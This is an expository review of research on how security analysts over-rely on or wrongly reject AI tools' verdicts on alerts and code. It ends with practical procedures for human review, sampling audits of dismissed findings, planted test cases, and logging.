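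Evidence for the shift in worry is limited too. Thurner and colleagues compare their participants with SOC staff in earlier studies, who complained mainly about false alarms. They did not follow the same people over time. The shift is still plausible, because false alarms are the main burden when analysts read every alert, and letting a model dismiss alerts gives them more reason to worry about what it dismissed.

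Interviews are a good way to learn what people fear, how they explain their behaviour and which precautions they take. A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output, which a laboratory experiment might not have revealed. Nearly all mentioned connecting models to an organisation's records as a way to reduce errors, but only one reported doing so.

Interviews can't establish how often analysts accept wrong advice or how many attacks they miss as a result. An analyst who wrongly dismissed an attack usually doesn't know it, so can't report it. Participants may also exaggerate how carefully they check the advice, although the researchers promised anonymity to reduce this. They volunteered for a study about language models, so they may be more interested in such models than most SOC staff are.

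### Rejecting correct advice

People can also lose the benefit of AI by ignoring it when it is right. In the experiments by Tariq and colleagues, ignoring good advice left more mistakes in the final answers than accepting bad advice added. Participants kept a wrong answer 14 times when the model had given the right one, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one eight times. When they started with a wrong answer and the model was right, they followed it two-thirds of the time.

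Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, looked at how such resistance develops. Participants sorted simulated alerts with advice from an AI tool that the researchers had designed to be wrong at times. Some participants accepted more and more of its advice and spent less time on each decision. Others became sceptical after early mistakes and kept checking and overriding the tool even when its later advice was correct. Both patterns tended to last once they had formed.

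The result is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper does not state how many people took part and reports no statistical tests, and not all participants were professional analysts. Its account of early errors is also unclear, because it compares people who met a misleading recommendation early on with those who did not, even though all participants saw the same alerts and advice in the same order. The difference may have been between people who noticed an early error and people who missed it. If so, the participants who became sceptical may have been more careful from the start.

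Analysts have good reason to doubt a tool that raises many false alarms. If only one in six of its alarms is real, rejecting any one of them will usually be right. Analysts go wrong if they stop looking at the evidence or keep rejecting the alarms after the tool has improved. The hour-long experiment with login alarms did not show that frequent false alarms make people miss more real attacks, but a SOC analyst may see false alarms from the same tool for years.

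Most of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms, so that a person could make the final decision. One manager had already seen a model repeatedly flag the company's nightly backups as possible data theft. If analysts learn to close those alerts without reading them, they may also close the alert for a real theft at night.

### Why people accept wrong advice

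People may be more likely to follow advice that sounds certain. Tariq and colleagues found that the odds of participants following Llama 2's verdict on an email were nearly five times as high when the verdict was definite as when it was hedged. Malamas and Koutras also report that people accepted assertive recommendations more readily, including some who had been sceptical. Neither result proves that wording alone caused the difference. Tariq and colleagues did not vary the wording independently, so the model may have sounded more certain about emails that were easier to judge. A fair test would give people the same verdict on the same email in both definite and cautious words.

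The evidence on explanations is weaker still. Many of the SOC staff wanted models to give reasons and sources so that they could check a verdict. One engineer objected that a model can give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer, and an analyst said that its citations are not always reliable. An explanation may help if it names a log entry that the analyst can check, but a fluent account of why the activity is harmless may only make checking seem unnecessary. In the email experiment, 98 per cent of the model's responses cited specific parts of the email, which left almost no responses without reasons for comparison.

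SOC staff also blamed a lack of expertise, saying that less experienced analysts trust automated suggestions more. Some participants thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, which would be a problem for teams that want to use AI to support junior staff. In the reverse engineering study, novices gained much more from AI than experts did, but the paper does not break down the results for the three invented overflows by expertise, so it does not show whether novices were also more likely to accept wrong advice. Older research on automation found over-reliance in experts as well as beginners.

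In the study by Basque and colleagues, people who often used AI for reverse engineering asked the model about 20 questions per program, compared with 35 for the others, but they did not understand the programs better or finish sooner. Experts also rated some AI features as useful even though their measured performance had barely changed, so a team should not rely on its most experienced members' impressions to decide whether a tool helps.

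Time pressure is a likely reason that analysts in a busy SOC accept wrong AI advice, since accepting a model's answer is the quickest way to close an alert. One expert in the reverse engineering study said AI had tempted them to work faster and less carefully. But haste can't be the whole explanation, because the code reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review took at least as long as those without it and still found few of the problems it had missed.

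Habit may matter more than any of these experiments could show, because participants used the tools for a few hours at most. The SOC manager whose model had flagged the backups warned that analysts who see a tool work well may skip one review, then another, until the tool is effectively making the decisions. Others mentioned exhaustion and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a model contributes to the decision. These are reasonable explanations from people who know the work, but these studies did not test them.

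Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without AI, while the researchers vary the model's reasons, sources and stated confidence. To estimate to within about 10 percentage points how often analysts catch wrong advice, researchers would need roughly 100 independent cases of wrong advice per condition. If the tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time, that means about 2,000 alerts per condition, unless the researchers plant errors.

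## Arranging human review and auditing dismissals

A team using an AI tool has to decide how people will check its verdicts without waiting for a 2,000-alert experiment. Every check takes reviewers' time, and most experiments on reducing over-reliance were done outside security.

### Which findings need a person

Any action that could do harm by itself, such as shutting down a server, should need a person's approval, however confident the tool is. For other findings, the team can weigh the cost of a review against the loss from a missed problem, as with scanner alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies this idea to SOC alerts. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, the paper's rule is to escalate any alert with at least a one in eleven chance (about 9 per cent) of being real. In the 1,000-alert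 example, only five of the 860 dismissed alerts are real, so reading all of them is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs at least 171 times as much as a needless investigation.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their rule in a simulation with two conventional classifiers. It did much better than a rule that escalated only alerts scoring above 70 per cent, which is how they assumed analysts treat displayed confidence. No analysts took part, so the result does not show how people would respond to such a display.

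The rule also needs trustworthy probabilities, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can't yet reliably express uncertainty. A team can instead use observable features to choose which dismissals a human reviews. A dismissal is worth reviewing if a search failed or returned nothing, the machine lacks monitoring, the system is critical, or the tool has often wrongly dismissed that type of flaw.

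### What the reviewer sees first

When a mistake would have serious consequences, reviewers should look at the alert or code before they see the AI's verdict. The security evidence for this is indirect. In the code review experiment described earlier, people who started from ChatGPT's review commented mostly on the lines it had flagged.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea by asking 199 laypeople to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI was right 75 per cent of the time. In some versions, people saw its suggestion immediately. In others, they had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. People followed wrong suggestions 64 per cent of the time when they saw them immediately and 48 per cent of the time in the other versions.

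The slower versions solved only part of the problem. When the AI was wrong, people chose the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time with the slower versions and 8 per cent with the others, but 49 per cent without any AI. Overall accuracy was about the same with both kinds of version, and people found the slower ones more complex. The three slower designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

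Such methods can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three of them did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In security, *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying advice may lead experienced analysts to ignore good recommendations. Its tool for intrusion alerts shows evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending a verdict.

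If a provisional verdict takes two minutes, requiring one first for all 140 flagged alerts in the earlier example adds nearly five hours of work. A team could require it only for alerts about critical systems.

Telling reviewers what to look for takes little effort. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change containing two vulnerabilities without AI help. Those asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities. Some of them also used a checklist based on the code review guide from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers tailored it to the code. A team can therefore start by asking reviewers to look for vulnerabilities before it spends time on a long checklist.

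### What to check at the source

A reviewer can't recheck everything, but should check the facts that decide the verdict against their original sources, such as the log entry, the function in the code or the supplier's advisory. The AI tool can make these checks easier.

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, so they could check whether it crossed a wall. The drawing made no difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest mazes, people who saw it followed wrong advice less often. An explanation seems to help most when checking it is much easier than solving the problem unaided.

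Explanations in words have mixed effects. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 people solving visual puzzles became more confident but no more accurate when they saw an explanation after the AI's answer. On written logic problems, people corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors when they saw its explanation and 27.5 per cent when they saw only its answer. Explanations may have helped more on the logic problems because a reader can check a written argument against the question.

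The most relevant security evidence comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The researchers spent 14 months in a university SOC, where six experienced analysts used their AI agent on real tickets. At first, the agent gave only text descriptions of what it had found in other systems. Analysts rarely used it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each source page, which the language model could not invent. The agent's share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4 per cent in the first four weeks to 48 per cent in the last four, though the researchers also changed the report layout during that time.

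Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of 105 reports. The researchers estimate that the three main users saved 30 to 50 per cent of their time, but that figure relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes.

The study is good evidence that analysts will accept a tool whose evidence they can check quickly, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. One analyst discovered an invented web address by asking where it had come from. Analysts changed 33 of the agent's 70 malicious or uncertain verdicts to benign, and the published counts imply that they left all 38 of its benign verdicts unchanged. Those 38 may all have been right, but nobody independently reinvestigated the 108 tickets to check.

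A screenshot also does not show what a search left out. In the hospital example, a screenshot of the mistimed search would have been genuine but shown no results. The record of a dismissal should therefore state which logs the agent searched, for what period and in which time zone, and whether any search failed.

### Confidence scores and warnings

Showing people how confident the AI is can help them decide when to follow its advice. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study outside security, seeing the AI's confidence made people more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Asking people to state their own confidence made little difference.

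This works only if the score reflects actual accuracy, and GPT-4o's scores did not in the threat intelligence test. A team that has not checked its tool's scores could instead show the tool's record on similar alerts, such as "right in 44 of the last 50".

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three other remedies on 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated quantities. One was a constant reminder to verify the advice, another highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and the third hinted at the answer without stating it. Only the reminder significantly improved people's ability to distinguish good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. On those questions, the other two made people more willing to reject wrong advice, but apparently right advice as well. A reminder takes almost no effort to add, but according to the paper, people may learn to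 ignore it over time.

### Training and accountability

There is little evidence on whether showing people known AI errors in training makes them better at catching new ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with AI experience gave up a right answer after wrong advice 32.3 per cent of the time, compared with 40.2 per cent for people without AI experience. This comparison is between people with different backgrounds and does not test training. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did. Training may still teach analysts which mistakes a tool makes, but a team should test afterwards whether the analysts catch more of those mistakes.

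Higher stakes seem to make people more careful. In another maze experiment by Vasconcelos, people followed wrong advice less often when a right answer paid more. In the university SOC, analysts signed their own reports and used an experimental agent at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues wonder whether analysts would trust the agent more once management formally approved it.

Some organisations haven't settled who is responsible for an AI mistake. A security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked whether it would be the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor. Recording the name of the person responsible for each dismissal answers part of that question, but it will improve decisions only if that person has time to check the evidence.

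### Who may dismiss a finding

Dismissing an alert should require stronger evidence than escalating it, because a dismissal usually ends the investigation. Four of the five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Having an agent review its own decision made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones.

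The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and can order another round of searches. On the same 1,247 alerts, this system missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4 per cent for the best earlier design. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, compared with at most 14.0 per cent for the earlier designs, and only about a dozen of those it sent were false alarms. It may do less well on other alerts, because the researchers designed it after studying failures on these ones.

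People can follow similar rules, although this test did not involve people. The AI tool could close an alert on its own only if audits have found few misses for that type of alert. A named person would approve other dismissals. A second person would also review the alert when wrongly dismissing it could be very harmful, or when the first reviewer wants to dismiss one that the tool rated as serious.

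Some teams already require two people to approve other decisions. One participant in Thurner and colleagues' interviews said his team releases a response playbook only after at least two people approve it. For code, *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends peer review and branch protection, a setting that blocks changes until they meet specified conditions. Neither source measures how many errors these rules catch.

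Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of real problems. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers together miss 4 per cent. If the second catches only half of what the first missed, perhaps because both read the same AI summary, they miss 10 per cent. The second reviewer should therefore look at the evidence before seeing the first reviewer's verdict. A second review doubles the labour cost, so most teams can afford it for only a small share of findings. A SOC can't publish its alerts, so it can't ask the public to challenge its assessments as curl can.

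### Sampling dismissed findings

To find out what the tool misses, a team has to reinvestigate some of the findings the tool dismissed. A random sample gives every dismissal the same chance of selection. If five of 860 dismissed findings are real problems, a random sample of 100 contains at least one of them about 46 per cent of the time. At the $36 per review given earlier, the sample costs $3,600. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take 387 reviews and cost about $13,900.

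Regular sampling is more informative than one audit. If four similar batches of dismissals each contain five real problems and the team samples 100 dismissals from each batch, it has a 92 per cent chance of selecting at least one of these problems.

A tool may still be dismissing real problems even if a sample of its dismissals contains no misses. If the true miss rate among dismissals is *r*, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no misses is about (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 300 dismissals and a miss rate of 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. So a team that finds no misses in 300 can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. If the tool has dismissed 10,000 findings, about 100 real problems could still be among them. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, the team would need to find no misses in about 3,000 dismissals.

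These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every real problem. An auditor who recognises only 80 per cent would have about a 39 per cent chance of finding a problem in the sample of 100, rather than 46 per cent. Mixing the sampled dismissals with ordinary alerts and hiding the tool's verdict may help, because people search less carefully when they expect to find nothing.

### Sampling by risk

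A team can find more misses with the same number of reviews if it concentrates on the dismissals most likely to be wrong. Suppose 160 of the 860 dismissals followed a search that returned nothing, and these contain four of the five real problems, while the other 700 contain one. If the team checks 80 of the 160 and 20 of the 700, it has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one problem, compared with 46 per cent if it draws 100 at random from all 860.

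The team must then correct for having checked one group more heavily. Each of the 80 dismissals sampled from that group represents two, and each of the 20 sampled from the other group represents 35.

| Group | Dismissals | Checked | Real problems found | Estimated real problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an empty search | 160 | 80 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| All others | 700 | 20 | 0 | 0 × 35 = 0 |
| Total | 860 | 100 | 2 | 4 |

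Without the weights, two problems in 100 reviews would suggest about 17 among the 860 dismissals, four times the weighted estimate of four. The weighted estimate is also uncertain because the team reviewed only 20 of the 700 low-risk dismissals. One problem among those 20 would have added 35 to the estimate, and even though the team found none, there could still be nearly 100 real problems among the 700. If the team wants a reliable total as well as a good chance of finding misses, it needs to check more of the low-risk group.

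### Planting known problems

Planted cases test a tool on problems whose answers the team already knows. For code review, the team can run the tool on old pull requests, as Airbnb did, or reintroduce old vulnerabilities in a private copy of the code. A SOC can replay recorded attacks or carry out authorised ones. Changing names and details makes a model less likely to recognise a published flaw.

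If a tool catches 36 of 40 planted problems, its measured recall is 90 per cent, but its true recall on similar problems could be from about 76 to 97 per cent. Planted problems may also be easier to catch than the ones attackers use. The team should include its own past misses in the test set and add new ones as it discovers them.

The reviewers need testing too. Someone outside the reviewing team can give them a real attack with an AI verdict of "harmless" and record whether they notice the error. A useful estimate of how often they do requires roughly 100 such cases, which would take about a year at two a week. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Too many planted errors could make analysts distrust good advice, as some participants in Malamas and Koutras's study did.

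Tests that use planted cases must not create new risks. Vulnerable code should stay where nobody can release it, and the person holding the list of planted cases must be available to stop an unnecessary emergency response. The team should also leave these cases out of its normal statistics.

### Comparing incidents with earlier dismissals

Whenever a team confirms an attack, it can search its dismissed alerts for the same machines, accounts, addresses and dates. If it finds related alerts, it should count both the alerts and the attacks, because one attack can set off hundreds of alerts. This check can uncover mistakes that a random sample would probably miss, but only for attacks that somebody eventually noticed.

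When a vulnerability is confirmed, the team can look up what happened when the AI tool last examined the code. If the tool never opened the file, it needs better instructions on where to look. If it opened the file and reported nothing, the team should add the flaw to the set of planted cases. If it reported the flaw and a person dismissed the report, the team should examine how people review the tool's findings. To tell these cases apart, the team has to keep records of dismissals, including the files and logs the tool opened, long enough to compare them with an attack discovered months later.

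### What to log and when to change the procedure

The right limits depend on a team's normal results, so it should record several weeks of them before it sets any.

| Figure to log | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|
| Overrides, separately for flagged and dismissed findings | Reviewers almost never change a dismissal, or the rate changes suddenly |
| Reversals, meaning dismissals that someone later reopens as real | Any serious case, or several of the same type |
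| Time per review | A sharp fall without easier alerts or better evidence |
| Planted problems caught by the tool and by reviewers | A lower share than in earlier tests |
| Failed or empty searches before a dismissal | A rise, which may mean that a log source has stopped working |
| Age of the oldest unread finding | Findings wait longer than the team's limit |

A low override rate may mean that the tool is good or that people have stopped checking. How often reviewers catch planted errors helps to distinguish the two. A long review time doesn't show that the review was effective either, because the code review experiment showed that slow reviews can still miss a lot.

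A team can calculate how many misses in a random sample of dismissals should trigger action. Suppose about 0.6 per cent of dismissed alerts are normally real, as in the 1,000-alert example, and the team checks 300 dismissals a month. It would expect to find one or two misses. Five or more would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so at five the team could stop the tool from closing alerts alone until someone has found the cause.

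The log should record the exact model and prompt behind each verdict. In the university SOC, analysts used prompts they had written themselves for 55 of the 108 tickets, and changing the prompt could affect what an agent misses.

After a model update or prompt change, the team should rerun a fixed set of old cases before letting the new version dismiss anything. Suppose the new version misses eight problems the old one caught and catches two the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine, so the result does not prove that the new version is worse. But a person should read the eight new misses. If most of them are of one type, the team can keep human review for that type while it tests more cases.
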